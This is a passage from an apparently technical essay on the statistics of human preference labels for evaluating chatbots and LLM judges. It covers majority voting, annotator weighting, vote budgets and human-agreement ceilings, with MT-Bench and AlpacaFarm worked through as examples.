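Voting makes the labels on the misleading comparisons worse. A single annotator picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, while a majority of three picks it 78.4% of the time. The votes don't reveal this problem, because annotators who share a bias agree. Researchers need outside evidence to detect it, such as a fact-check or a version of the comparison in which both answers are equally long.

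### Contested comparisons

Voting also adds little when there is no majority opinion to find. Suppose that 40% of comparisons are contested and split people evenly, while on the remaining 60% each person picks the better answer 95% of the time. Two people then agree on this share of comparisons:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (0.95² + 0.05²) = 74.3%

If all comparisons were alike, 74.3% agreement would imply that each annotator is right 84.9% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right about 94% of the time.

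A majority of three votes reproduces the population's choice on 99.3% of the clear comparisons, but on the contested ones the label is random. If those random labels count as right half the time, overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.993 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 80%. A single vote would give 77%. More votes cannot raise accuracy above 80% because all the remaining error comes from contested comparisons.

The researcher cannot discover the mistake from how often panels of three split. When three people choose between two options, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so the rate at which pairs agree determines the share of unanimous panels. That share is 61.5% whether 40% of comparisons are contested or all are equally hard. Panels of five, however, split 3–2 on 26% of comparisons in the mixed example and on 17% if all are equally hard. The researcher could also show the same comparisons to a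 second panel of three, which would choose the same label 79% of the time in the mixed example and 88% of the time if all are equally hard.

Real comparisons vary widely in difficulty, though they fall along a range rather than into two groups. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, two workers agreed on 56% to 69% of comments about contested topics and on more than 90% of comments about clear-cut ones.

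### Ties and split panels

A panel may not produce a majority. Four annotators can split 2–2, and three annotators with a tie option can each choose something different. If three people chose at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie, 22% of panels would have no majority.

This problem arose in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), where four annotators compared pairs of texts and had three options. A majority required three of the four votes, which annotators voting at random would reach only a third of the time. The researchers therefore also combined the votes with a statistical model, described below, that can assign a label without a majority. Its labels agreed moderately well with the majority-vote labels.

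Simple rules for breaking ties can favor one chatbot. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which combines labels from eleven language models, breaks ties by taking the label that comes first alphabetically. This is harmless if the labels have no meaningful order, but if "A" always stands for the same chatbot, that chatbot wins every evenly split panel. With four votes per comparison and the mix of clear and contested comparisons above, about 16% of panels split evenly, so the rule would give chatbot A a 58% win rate against an equally good opponent. Choosing at random avoids this bias but still records a winner where the panel found none.

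Researchers can record a split panel as a tie, but then four people who see no difference between the answers get the same label as four people with strong, opposite preferences. Asking a fifth person to settle a 2–2 split does not help if the comparison is contested, because that person is equally likely to choose either answer.

Another common solution is to drop comparisons on which annotators disagree. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out those with high disagreement, which cut the number of comparisons from about 12,000 to about 10,000.

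Dropping comparisons on which annotators disagreed makes the remaining labels seem more reliable than they are. In the mixed example, if researchers keep only comparisons with three unanimous votes, agreement among the remaining votes is 100% by construction, but a new annotator would match the labels only 88% of the time. Contested comparisons still make up about one in six of those kept, because when tastes are evenly divided, three annotators vote the same way a quarter of the time. The result also no longer represents the original set of prompts, since most of the hardest choices are gone.

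### Weighting annotators by their accuracy

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators equal influence. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so the researchers would get more accurate results by using only the first annotator's answers.

The difficulty is finding out who is accurate when nobody knows the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this for medical records, in which different doctors may record different facts about the same patient. Applied to comparisons, their method works as follows:

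1. Give each comparison a provisional label, such as its majority label.
2. Treat these labels as correct and count how often each annotator departs from them. The result is a small table for each annotator, showing how often they vote A, B or tie when the label is A, and likewise for the other labels.
3. Use the tables to calculate the probability of each possible label for every comparison. Start with how common the label is overall, then multiply by the probability that each annotator would have voted as they did if that label were true.
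4. Recount everyone's errors using the new probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

In the example above, suppose the strong annotator votes A and the other two vote B, with both labels equally common. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better, so A has an 80% chance of being better even though B won the vote. The tables also account for annotators who favor one label. If someone calls nearly everything a tie, their tie votes count for little, but their rare votes for a winner can count for a lot.

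Annotators do not all have to judge the same comparisons. Stan's *data coding models*, a guide for users of a statistics program, describes an extension for incomplete data. The annotators' comparisons must still overlap enough to compare annotators with each other, and each person must cast enough votes to fill in the table. With three options, the method has to estimate six probabilities per annotator, and ten votes are far too few for that.

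Weighting annotators' votes can also do worse than a plain majority. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat more complex models with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the complex models overfitted to noise. Weighting is more useful when annotators differ widely in skill. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for labels from several language models if kappa is below 0.4, if some models have systematic biases or if items vary in difficulty.

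More data does not correct errors that annotators share. *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out that the method assumes the most frequent answer is usually correct. If most annotators favor longer answers, the method will rate them as accurate and give less weight to the few who checked the facts.

The method also handles contested comparisons poorly, because it assumes that every comparison has one true label and doesn't account for difficulty. In the mixed example with three equally good annotators, it would estimate that each is 85% accurate, so whenever they split 2–1 it would give the majority label an 85% chance of being right. The real figure is about 60%, because 78% of these splits come from contested comparisons. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* explains that an alternative called GLAD adds a difficulty score for each item but assumes that an annotator's errors are equally likely in both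 directions. GLAD can identify a comparison as hard, but it still assumes that one answer is correct.

*AGORA* (2026) shows a related limit for scores given by language models. If true quality varies continuously, Dawid and Skene's method can't reach the best achievable accuracy, however many items there are, because it forces quality into a few categories. The method also ignores the order of the categories, so it treats a tie as no closer to A than B is.

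On a site like Arena, only one person votes on each comparison, so there are no overlapping votes to weigh. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, instead estimate the strength of the chatbots and the quality of the annotators together. As in Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator either judges properly or flips a coin, and the annotator's quality, q, is the probability of judging properly:

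chance of choosing A = q × (A's chance under Bradley–Terry) + (1 − q) / 2

In the model, if A should win 80% of the time, an annotator with a quality of 0.5 will choose A 65% of the time. The researchers tested the model on MT-Bench and other datasets. In a set of image comparisons by unscreened annotators, it correctly ranked the original image above the compressed copies, while two other models did not. But like Dawid and Skene's method, it can wrongly rate an annotator with unusual but consistent taste as careless.

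### How majority labels exaggerate a common preference

Majority labels can distort a win rate even if every annotator is careful. Suppose two chatbots differ only in how much they write, and on every prompt 60% of people prefer the longer answer. The wordier chatbot wins 60% of individual votes. If researchers use the majority label from three votes, it wins 65% of comparisons. It wins 68% with five votes and 83% with 21. The win rate rises as researchers collect more votes per comparison, even though people's preferences stay the same.

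Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, that majority voting always discards the less popular opinion, so the discarded votes are not a random sample. With three votes on two options, it discards up to a third of the votes.

A simulation compared majority voting with pairwise comparison, using 512 items, such as internet comments, and 100 raters. Under majority voting, three raters labeled each item as having or lacking some quality, such as toxicity. Under the pairwise method, raters said which of two items had more of it, and an Elo formula converted the results into scores. With equal numbers of judgments, the pairwise method was more accurate if raters had very different thresholds for calling something toxic. If raters differed mainly in how toxic each comment seemed to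 them, the methods tied, and the pairwise method was more accurate only when it received more judgments than majority voting. It was also less affected by random voters and shared biases.

This is only partial evidence against majority voting in chatbot studies. Much of the advantage came from asking raters to compare two comments, which requires no threshold for toxicity, and chatbot studies already ask for comparisons. Letting every judgment affect the final score is the part that still applies to them. Narimanzadeh and colleagues compared the Elo method with majority voting only in simulation. They also paid Mechanical Turk workers to compare 41 Twitter conversations, with two votes on each of the 820 possible pairs, but used those votes to study how many comparisons the Elo method needs.

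### Real differences of preference

The best evidence that majority labels hide real disagreement is Zhang and colleagues' analysis of divided comparisons, described earlier. For example, people favor longer answers overall, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, and a majority label keeps only the overall preference.

That loss affects chatbots trained on the labels. Developers commonly train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. The model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators had agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most had called a tie. A chatbot trained this way would learn to favor one side of a disagreement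 almost as strongly as it favored answers that annotators agreed were better.

Training on every vote instead of the majority label did not solve the problem. A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, which cannot show whether everyone finds the answer mediocre or half the people love it and half hate it. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a model that predicts both an average score and how much opinions will vary. When given two comparisons, one of them strongly divided, it identified the divided one 62% of the time on MultiPref, against 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. This is a modest success, but the new model was no less accurate at predicting individual votes, where both models scored 66%.

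Automated tests can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In 21 cases, the issue was whether to comply with a request or refuse it, and the judge always preferred compliance. In six others, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt, and the judge preferred the other chatbot's response in five of them. A developer who chose a cautious policy would lose points for it, even though many people would support that choice. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, which is reasonable if the test's description makes clear that it covers only prompts on which people largely agree.

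### More prompts or more votes

Researchers with money for 900 votes could collect one vote on each of 900 prompts or three on each of 300. To estimate a win rate, they should choose the 900 prompts. If N is the number of prompts and K is the number of votes on each, the variance of the estimated win rate is:

variance = (between + within / K) / N

"Between" is the variance of a chatbot's true share of support across prompts, and "within" is the average variance of individual votes on the same prompt. Extra votes per prompt reduce only the within part of the estimate's variance, while extra prompts reduce both parts. For a fixed total of T = N × K votes, with N prompts and K votes on each, the estimate's variance is (K × between + within) / T, which is smallest when K is 1.

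The mixed example gives realistic numbers. If two chatbots are equally good and each is better on half of the clear comparisons, the between-prompt variance is 0.12 and the within-prompt variance is 0.13.

| How the 900 votes are used | 95% margin of error on the win rate |
|---|---|
| One vote on each of 900 prompts | ±3.3 points |
| Three votes on each of 300 prompts, counting every vote | ±4.6 points |
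| Three votes on each of 300 prompts, counting majority labels | ±5.7 points |

With three votes per prompt, the researchers would need almost 1,800 votes to match the precision of 900 prompts with one vote each. Majority labels are the least precise for the same number of votes because they reduce three votes to one.

The calculation assumes prompts are free. If an expert has to write each one, several votes per prompt can be worthwhile. The best number of votes is √[(variance within prompts / variance between prompts) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a vote)]. In this example, it reaches three when a prompt costs about nine times as much as a vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* covers more complicated designs, in which researchers divide the variance among several sources before deciding how many items and raters they need.

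Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, then simulated smaller studies by drawing from nearly 140,000 ratings. They measured how often a repeat study would preserve the direction of every significant difference found in the original. One rating on each document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. They warn that this may not hold for less expert raters, whose judgments could vary more. In the formula above, noisier votes narrow the advantage of using more prompts but never reverse it.

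The formula leaves out the annotators' own leanings. If five people cast all the votes and their personal support for a chatbot typically differs from the population's by 5 points, this adds a margin of about ±4.4 points that extra prompts can't remove. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters to track who gave each rating. They used a dataset of social media comments in which the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers treated every rating as independent, 500 ratings appeared to be enough to tell two models apart by how well they matched the majority label. When they accounted for the batches, they needed 2,500. A study should therefore spread its votes over many annotators as well as many prompts.

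### Checking individual comparisons

A single vote is not enough to find out whether an LLM judge is right on a particular comparison, since the vote may be a mistake or a minority view. Researchers can estimate how many votes they need from the Spearman–Brown formula, in which r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same item:

reliability of the average of k votes = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

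*PainterBench* (2026), which has people rate drawings made by language models, uses the formula to choose how many ratings to collect for a reliability of at least 0.75. In an earlier collection of drawings, the correlation between two creativity ratings was 0.39, which would require five ratings per drawing. *PainterBench* allowed for a lower correlation and collected 12. For comparisons, a weighted kappa is a rough substitute for the correlation. Reaching the same reliability would take five votes per comparison at the kappa of HelpSteer2's unfiltered votes (0.389) and nine at MultiPref's (0.268).

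Establishing that a comparison is contested takes many votes on that comparison. Researchers need about 47 to distinguish a 70–30 split from an even one. Distinguishing a 70% win rate from an even one takes about the same number, but those votes can be spread across different comparisons.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off between labeling more items and collecting more votes per item when evaluating models meant to label items as people do, such as LLM judges. They simulated one model that answered exactly as the human population would and another with 30% noise mixed in. They then looked for the smallest budget needed to tell the two apart and the number of votes per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

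| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the full split of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 votes, 1 per item | 1,000 votes, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 votes, 1 per item | 500 votes, 80 per item |
| Offensive text rated in 21 countries | 2,500 votes, 2 per item | 1,000 votes, 140 per item |

More items are better for matching the majority vote, although a dataset with 12 possible labels did best with 100 votes per item. Many votes per item are better when the goal is to match how the votes split. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

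Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from the *Forest vs Tree* results that the usual three to five raters are often too few. That is true for measuring the range of opinion, but the best design for matching the majority on these three datasets used fewer than three. Collecting 120 votes per item also means that a budget of 1,000 votes covers only eight items, far too few to represent what people ask a chatbot. The simulated models also gave several answers per item, which the researchers combined by majority. This reduced the noisy model's disadvantage as the number of votes rose, so part of the case for single votes may come from how the simulation worked.

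A study could split its budget, collecting single votes on most prompts to estimate the win rate and 10 or more votes on each prompt in a random sample to learn how often people are divided.

### Decisions that need a single answer

Defenders of majority voting can reply that many decisions need one answer. A company has to choose a default chatbot, and a chatbot asked an unsafe question must either help or refuse. Majority rule also has a strong claim to fairness when there are two options. May's theorem shows that it is then the only rule that treats all voters and both options equally, always lets one more vote break a tie, and never counts a vote against the option it supports. Narimanzadeh and colleagues criticize majority voting but also defend the average opinion as a useful target for practical systems.

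Researchers can choose between two chatbots without reducing each comparison to a single label. Suppose that on 60 of 100 prompts, 55% of people prefer chatbot A, and on the other 40, 90% prefer chatbot B. With large panels, A wins the majority label on 60 prompts and B on 40. If the researchers count all the votes instead, B wins with 63%. A company choosing between the two would probably want B, because a random user with a random prompt is more likely to prefer it.

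When a comparison needs its own label, the majority's choice is only one option. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the chatbot to refuse whenever any user thinks it should. Majority labels alone are not enough to apply that rule. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were first published with only combined labels, and the research on diverging preferences became possible when the datasets' creators helped release the individual votes.

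## The limit that human disagreement places on judge scores

Because people disagree, even an ideal LLM judge would score below 100% when tested against human votes. The highest score it could reach is called the human ceiling. An ideal judge can usually score higher than the rate at which two people agree, though many papers use that rate as the ceiling. On MT-Bench's opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

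Treating agreement between human raters as a limit on a model's accuracy is a mistake at least as old as MT-Bench. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) said that this agreement "effectively sets a ceiling" on accuracy, but it also reported that GPT-4 matched the correct grades more often than expert raters agreed with each other when sorting answers into three classes. If agreement were a real limit, a model could exceed it only by luck.

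### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose every comparison has one best answer, and each annotator picks it with probability p, whatever the others do. Two annotators agree when both pick it or both miss it:

agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

An ideal judge always picks the best answer, so it agrees with a person whenever that person is right. Its score against one person is therefore p. Solving the equation for p gives:

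ceiling = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

In MT-Bench, two people agree 81% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a judge's agreement with one person at about 89%. The ceiling is higher than 81% because either of two people can make a mistake, while an ideal judge makes none.

Under the same model, a judge that picks the best answer with probability q agrees with a person qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) of the time, where p is the person's probability of picking the best answer. GPT-4's score of 85% implies that it picked the best answer about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for a typical annotator. These estimates are rough. The 81% agreement between people comes from 479 pairs of votes, and sampling error alone could put the ceiling on judge scores anywhere from 87% to 92%.

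The formula also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, which makes the ceiling too high when some are contested. If people split evenly on a comparison, even an ideal judge matches a randomly picked person only half the time. If everyone agreed on 62% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 38%, two people would agree on 62% + 19% = 81% of comparisons, and no judge could match a randomly picked person more often than that. Real comparisons lie between these extremes, so an agreement rate of 81% is compatible with any ceiling from 81% to 89%.

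In the earlier example where 40% of comparisons were contested, the formula puts the ceiling at 85%, which is 8 points above the true ceiling of 77%. A judge that scored 77% would therefore appear to have room for improvement when it had none.

The model also does not account for errors that people share. When people share errors, the ceiling is the best possible score for predicting what they choose, and a judge that always picked the better answer would score below it.

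With ties counted, people agreed with each other on 63% of MT-Bench's opening questions. If mistakes are spread evenly over the two other options, the same reasoning gives a ceiling on a judge's score of between 63% and 78%. GPT-4 scored 66%.

### MT-Bench's own upper bound

Zheng and colleagues proposed that the upper bound is how often a person agrees with the majority of human votes, not how often two people agree. For the opening questions, a person agreed with the majority 81% of the time with ties and 90% without.

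The problem is that the person's own vote helps to decide the majority. Suppose a comparison has two votes. If they match, both people agree with the majority. If they differ, there is no majority, and the paper's rule gives each person half credit. The result depends only on how often the two people agree:

agreement with the majority = (1 + agreement between two people) / 2

| MT-Bench questions | Two people agree | Formula gives | Published figure |
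|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, with ties | 63% | 81.5% | 81% |
| Opening, without ties | 81% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 67% | 83.5% | 83% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 82% | 91% | 91% |

All four published figures match the formula to within rounding, so the upper bound probably contains almost no information beyond the original agreement rates. Anyone could check this inference from the published rates against the released votes. Some comparisons must have had more than two votes, because 892 votes at two per comparison would make only 446 pairs, and the study counted 721. The formula also holds for three votes on two options, but it gives slightly too high a result for larger panels.

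Including a person's own vote in the majority makes the bound too high, especially when people rarely agree. Two people who vote by coin flip would agree half the time, but each would match their two-person majority 75% of the time. With three options, random voters would match it 67% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4's 66%. The table compares this measure with the range of true ceilings.

| Two people agree | Ceiling if people either all agree or split evenly | Ceiling if all comparisons are equally hard | Person's agreement with a majority that includes their vote |
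|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% | 82.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 85% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% | 90.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |

At MT-Bench's level of agreement without ties, the published bound of 90% happens to be close to the 89% from the formula for equally hard comparisons. In a study with 60% agreement, the method behind the published bound would overstate the ceiling by at least 8 points.

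Small panels also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Zheng and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's 85% agreement rate that its judgments closely match those of the majority of people. But on opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with the majority almost exactly as often as with individuals (67% and 66% with ties included, 85% for both without). A comparison's only vote is also its majority, and when two votes differ, GPT-4 gets half credit, which equals its average agreement with the two people. Larger panels would be needed to show that GPT-4 follows the majority more closely than it follows individuals.

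### Leaving out the person's own vote

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing both individual people and simulated annotators with the majority vote of three people. A person whose vote was not part of the majority matched it 66% of the time, and the simulated annotators matched 65% of the time. The simulated annotators were a pool of 13 judges built from three language models with different prompts. A single GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

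This leave-one-out agreement shows how well a typical person would do at the judge's task, but an ideal judge might score higher. If all comparisons were equally hard, a leave-one-out rate of 66% would mean that each person picks the best answer 74% of the time and a majority of three picks it 83% of the time. An ideal judge would then score 83% against the majority. If people either all agreed or split evenly on each comparison, the ceiling would be 66%. The simulated annotators did about as well as a person, but a better judge might have scored up to 18 points higher.

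The study's measure of bias has the same problem as MT-Bench's upper bound. Dubois and colleagues took the majority of four human votes and measured how often each judge's usual choice differed from it. The difference was 33% for GPT-4 and 38% for the simulated pool. Human bias was zero by definition, because the human majority was compared with itself. Given a leave-one-out rate of 66%, a second panel of four people would differ from the first on roughly 28% to 34% of comparisons. Most or all of GPT-4's apparent bias is therefore no more than the difference expected between two groups of people.

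### Fair and unfair comparisons

A human score is a fair standard for a judge only if researchers calculate both scores the same way. In the table, a hypothetical judge and each human annotator pick the best answer 80% of the time, and each majority comes from three votes.

| Judge's score | Human score beside it | Fair? | Result for the equally good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against one person | One person against another | Yes | 68% and 68% |
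| Against the majority | Held-out person against the majority of three others | Yes | 74% and 74% |
| Against the majority | One person against another | No, it favors the judge | 74% and 68% |
| Against one person | Person against a majority that includes their vote | No, it penalizes the judge | 68% and 84% |
| Against the majority | Person against a majority that includes their vote | No, it penalizes the judge | 74% and 84% |

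The judge's score also depends on the size of the panel. If the majority came from five votes, the score would rise from 74% to 77% without any change in the judge's choices.

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with each other 81% of the time, but the two rates cover different sets of comparisons. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed. Dropping ties therefore removed the comparisons on which GPT-4 contradicted itself, which are probably harder than average. The 81% includes any of those comparisons on which two people each picked a winner.

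Votes from Chatbot Arena show how much dropping ties can raise a weak judge's score. The last column gives the share of comparisons on which both the judge and the person picked a winner.

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties counted | Agreement with people, ties dropped | Comparisons kept after dropping ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

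GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points with ties included and by 3 with ties excluded. The judges look similar without ties because Claude's score then covers fewer than half of the comparisons.

With ties included, the evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other is weak. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the follow-ups, the rates were 66% and 67%. Even the four-point lead GPT-4 had without ties is about as large as its margin of error, which would be roughly 4 points if all votes were independent.

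### Judges in recent studies

Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini as judges of conversations in which one language model played a customer and another helped the customer book a restaurant or hotel. The judges chose which of two conversations the customer would find more satisfying. Two people recruited through Prolific also judged each of 175 pairs of conversations.

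Excluding ties, the two people agreed 65.1% of the time, while the judges agreed with people 76.3% of the time on average. If all comparisons were equally hard, the highest agreement a judge could reach with people would be 77.5%, leaving the judges almost no room to improve. But the published figures imply that both people picked a winner on only about 110 pairs, so their agreement rate has a margin of error of about 9 points, which would put the ceiling anywhere from 67% to 85%.

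The two people agreed with each other but disagreed with a judge on only 7 or 8 of the 175 pairs, which also suggests that the judges were close to the ceiling. Even an ideal judge would disagree with them on about five or six pairs if both people occasionally made the same mistake by chance.

On pairs where the two judges made the same choice, they agreed with people 83.2% of the time. This figure can exceed the estimated ceiling of 77.5% because that ceiling applies to the full set of comparisons. Pairs on which the two judges agree are probably easier, so people would also agree with each other more often on them.

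With ties counted, people agreed with each other 47.4% of the time and with the judges 59.0% of the time. People called a tie in 22% of their votes, so a judge that never calls a tie could not score above 78% in this study, however well it picked winners. Gemma 4 called a tie on 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini on 7.4%.

In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, such as a model's answer to a work request and a human expert's. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. The experts spent over an hour on an average comparison, so haste probably doesn't explain most of their disagreement. The paper describes the grader as only 5% below the human rate. If every comparison had a winner, the highest agreement with experts that any grader could reach would be between 71% and 82%, and this grader could be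 as much as 16 points below it.

Two other studies asked yes-or-no questions. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable chatbot behavior, six people each decided whether 30 responses had broken a given rule. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional work, experts checked specific facts, such as whether a calculated value was within an allowed range, and were unanimous on 99.7% of the criteria.

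| Source | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree | Range for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, opening questions without ties | 81% | 85% | 81–89% |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, without ties | 65.1% | 76.3% | 65–77.5% |
| *GDPval*, if every comparison has a winner | 71% | 66% | 71–82% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 86.7% | 89–94% |
| *MKA* | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8–99.9% |

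The ranges in the table leave out sampling error. They narrow as people approach perfect agreement, so it makes almost no difference that *MKA* calls human agreement the ceiling. Its judge disagreed with a person on 3.8% of criteria, about 19 times the 0.2% on which two people disagreed. The paper also reports that the judge reached 96.4% of the ceiling, which makes this gap look small.

### Ceilings borrowed from other tasks

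Agreement rates range from 65% to 99.8%, so a study needs its own human standard. *MindTailor*, the emotional support study, instead used MT-Bench's rates of 63% with ties and 81% without. Its main judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with psychology experts 64% of the time with ties and 74% without. The paper concludes that the judge matched the human standard with ties and fell slightly short of it without them.

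Neither conclusion means much unless the experts agreed with one another as often as MT-Bench's annotators did. A judge that scored 74% would be doing very well if two psychologists agreed on the better supportive reply only 65% of the time, but badly if they agreed 90% of the time.

The study's own data suggest that its experts agreed less than MT-Bench's annotators. Five experts rated replies on a five-point scale, and at first their agreement was low. The researchers then clarified the criteria and asked experts with outlying scores to reconsider them on the samples with the most disagreement. The final reliability of the five experts' average rating was 0.645, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, one expert's ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.27.

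The method of comparison also affected the judge's score. The experts had rated replies instead of choosing between them, so the researchers converted the ratings into winners and ties. When they used the experts' overall rankings instead of their average ratings, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts fell from 64% to 57% with ties included and from 74% to 66% without them. MT-Bench's annotators voted directly, so their agreement rate includes no conversion error.

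Several experts had rated the same replies, so the researchers could have converted each expert's ratings into winners, calculated how often two experts agreed, and compared that rate with the judge's. This would have been a better standard because both rates would have come from the same replies and the same conversion.

*MindTailor* reports that its three LLM judges agreed with each other 82% to 91% of the time, excluding ties, and compares this with the 81% agreement between people in MT-Bench. High agreement between judges shows that the results depend little on which judge is used, but it doesn't show that the judges agree with people. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other on 94% of opening questions, excluding ties, while each agreed with people on 85%.

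Models can agree because they make the same mistakes. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges whose scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.28 and 0.34). The judges' scores correlated more closely with each other, and were on average 23 and 10 points higher than people's.

### Better judgment or common taste

A judge may agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than a typical person. It may also have learned what most people like, including their shared mistakes. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

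In the earlier example of a shared preference for long answers, most people pick the worse answer on the 20% of comparisons where it is longer, and two people agree 66% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with a person | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better answer | 70% | 100% |
| Always picks the more popular answer | 78% | 80% |

Both judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other (66%), but the less accurate judge has the higher agreement rate. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would therefore pick the one that is worse at finding the better answer. That judge is still the right choice if the aim is to predict which chatbot people will choose.

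Real judges share some preferences with people. Dubois and colleagues report that the simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm chose the longer answer 64% of the time, close to the 62% for people. Some of the judges' agreement with people could therefore come from length, which a judge can compare without understanding the answers. This doesn't prove a shared mistake, because longer answers may often be better.

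Zheng and colleagues tested whether model judges prefer longer answers even when the added text contains no new information. They took 23 answers that contained lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items, and added the reworded items to the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 8.7%. GPT-4's high agreement with people therefore cannot come only from a preference for length.

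GPT-4 did much worse when an answer could be objectively wrong. On 10 math questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. In one, a customer bought books for $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 found the correct total of $280 when it solved the problem alone, but when shown answers of $115 and $295, it endorsed $295 and repeated the wrong sum. Asking it to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures to six, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced them to three. The same kind of judge later scored 85%, so a judge can have a high average score and still have serious weaknesses on particular questions.

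Careless annotators can also make a judge look better than people. Suppose that a judge and every person pick the better answer 90% of the time. Two people then agree 82% of the time, and the judge agrees with each person equally often. Now suppose that people flip a coin on a fifth of their votes. Agreement between two people falls to 70% because both sometimes guess, while agreement between the judge and a person falls only to 76% because only the person guesses. The judge now appears better than people, although it is no more accurate than a person who pays attention.

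A judge can also match people's average accuracy even though its votes vary much less than theirs. In AlpacaFarm, a held-out human vote differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time. When Dubois and colleagues ran the same test on repeated GPT-4 votes, the rate was only 10%, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as another person did. Its disagreements with people mostly reflected stable preferences.

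That difference affected the models trained on the votes. With human votes, chatbots improved for a while and then got worse as the researchers trained them harder to satisfy a reward model. The decline did not appear with GPT-4's votes, so researchers who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that they could safely train further. GPT-4's agreement rate did not reveal this problem. To reproduce the human pattern, the team had to use several judges and reverse a quarter of their choices at random.

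Researchers could distinguish a judge's accuracy from its agreement with common taste by testing it on math problems with known answers or on pairs in which only the shorter answer is correct. When one answer is better only because people prefer it, matching the popular choice is a reasonable goal.

### When annotators see the judge's answer

All of these comparisons depend on people voting independently of the judge. MT-Bench's annotators did not always do so, because those who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning and were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases.

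Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the published 85% agreement rate counts the original or the revised votes, and the difference could be large. If it counts original votes, the rate would rise to about 90% after a third of the people who disagreed switched. If it counts revised votes, the original rate was about 77%.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones. Some annotators probably did notice something they had missed. In one example, GPT-4 pointed out that an answer had ignored a request to address the ethical dilemmas of bioenergy. But only people who disagreed with GPT-4 saw an argument against their choice. Those who agreed with it might have changed their votes just as often if they had seen a good argument for the other answer.

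When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it preferred whichever came first. In one order, it praised the first answer for covering dress and language. When the order was reversed, it praised the other answer for covering titles and eye contact. Both explanations sound reasonable, so an annotator's willingness to accept one is weak evidence that GPT-4 identified the better answer.

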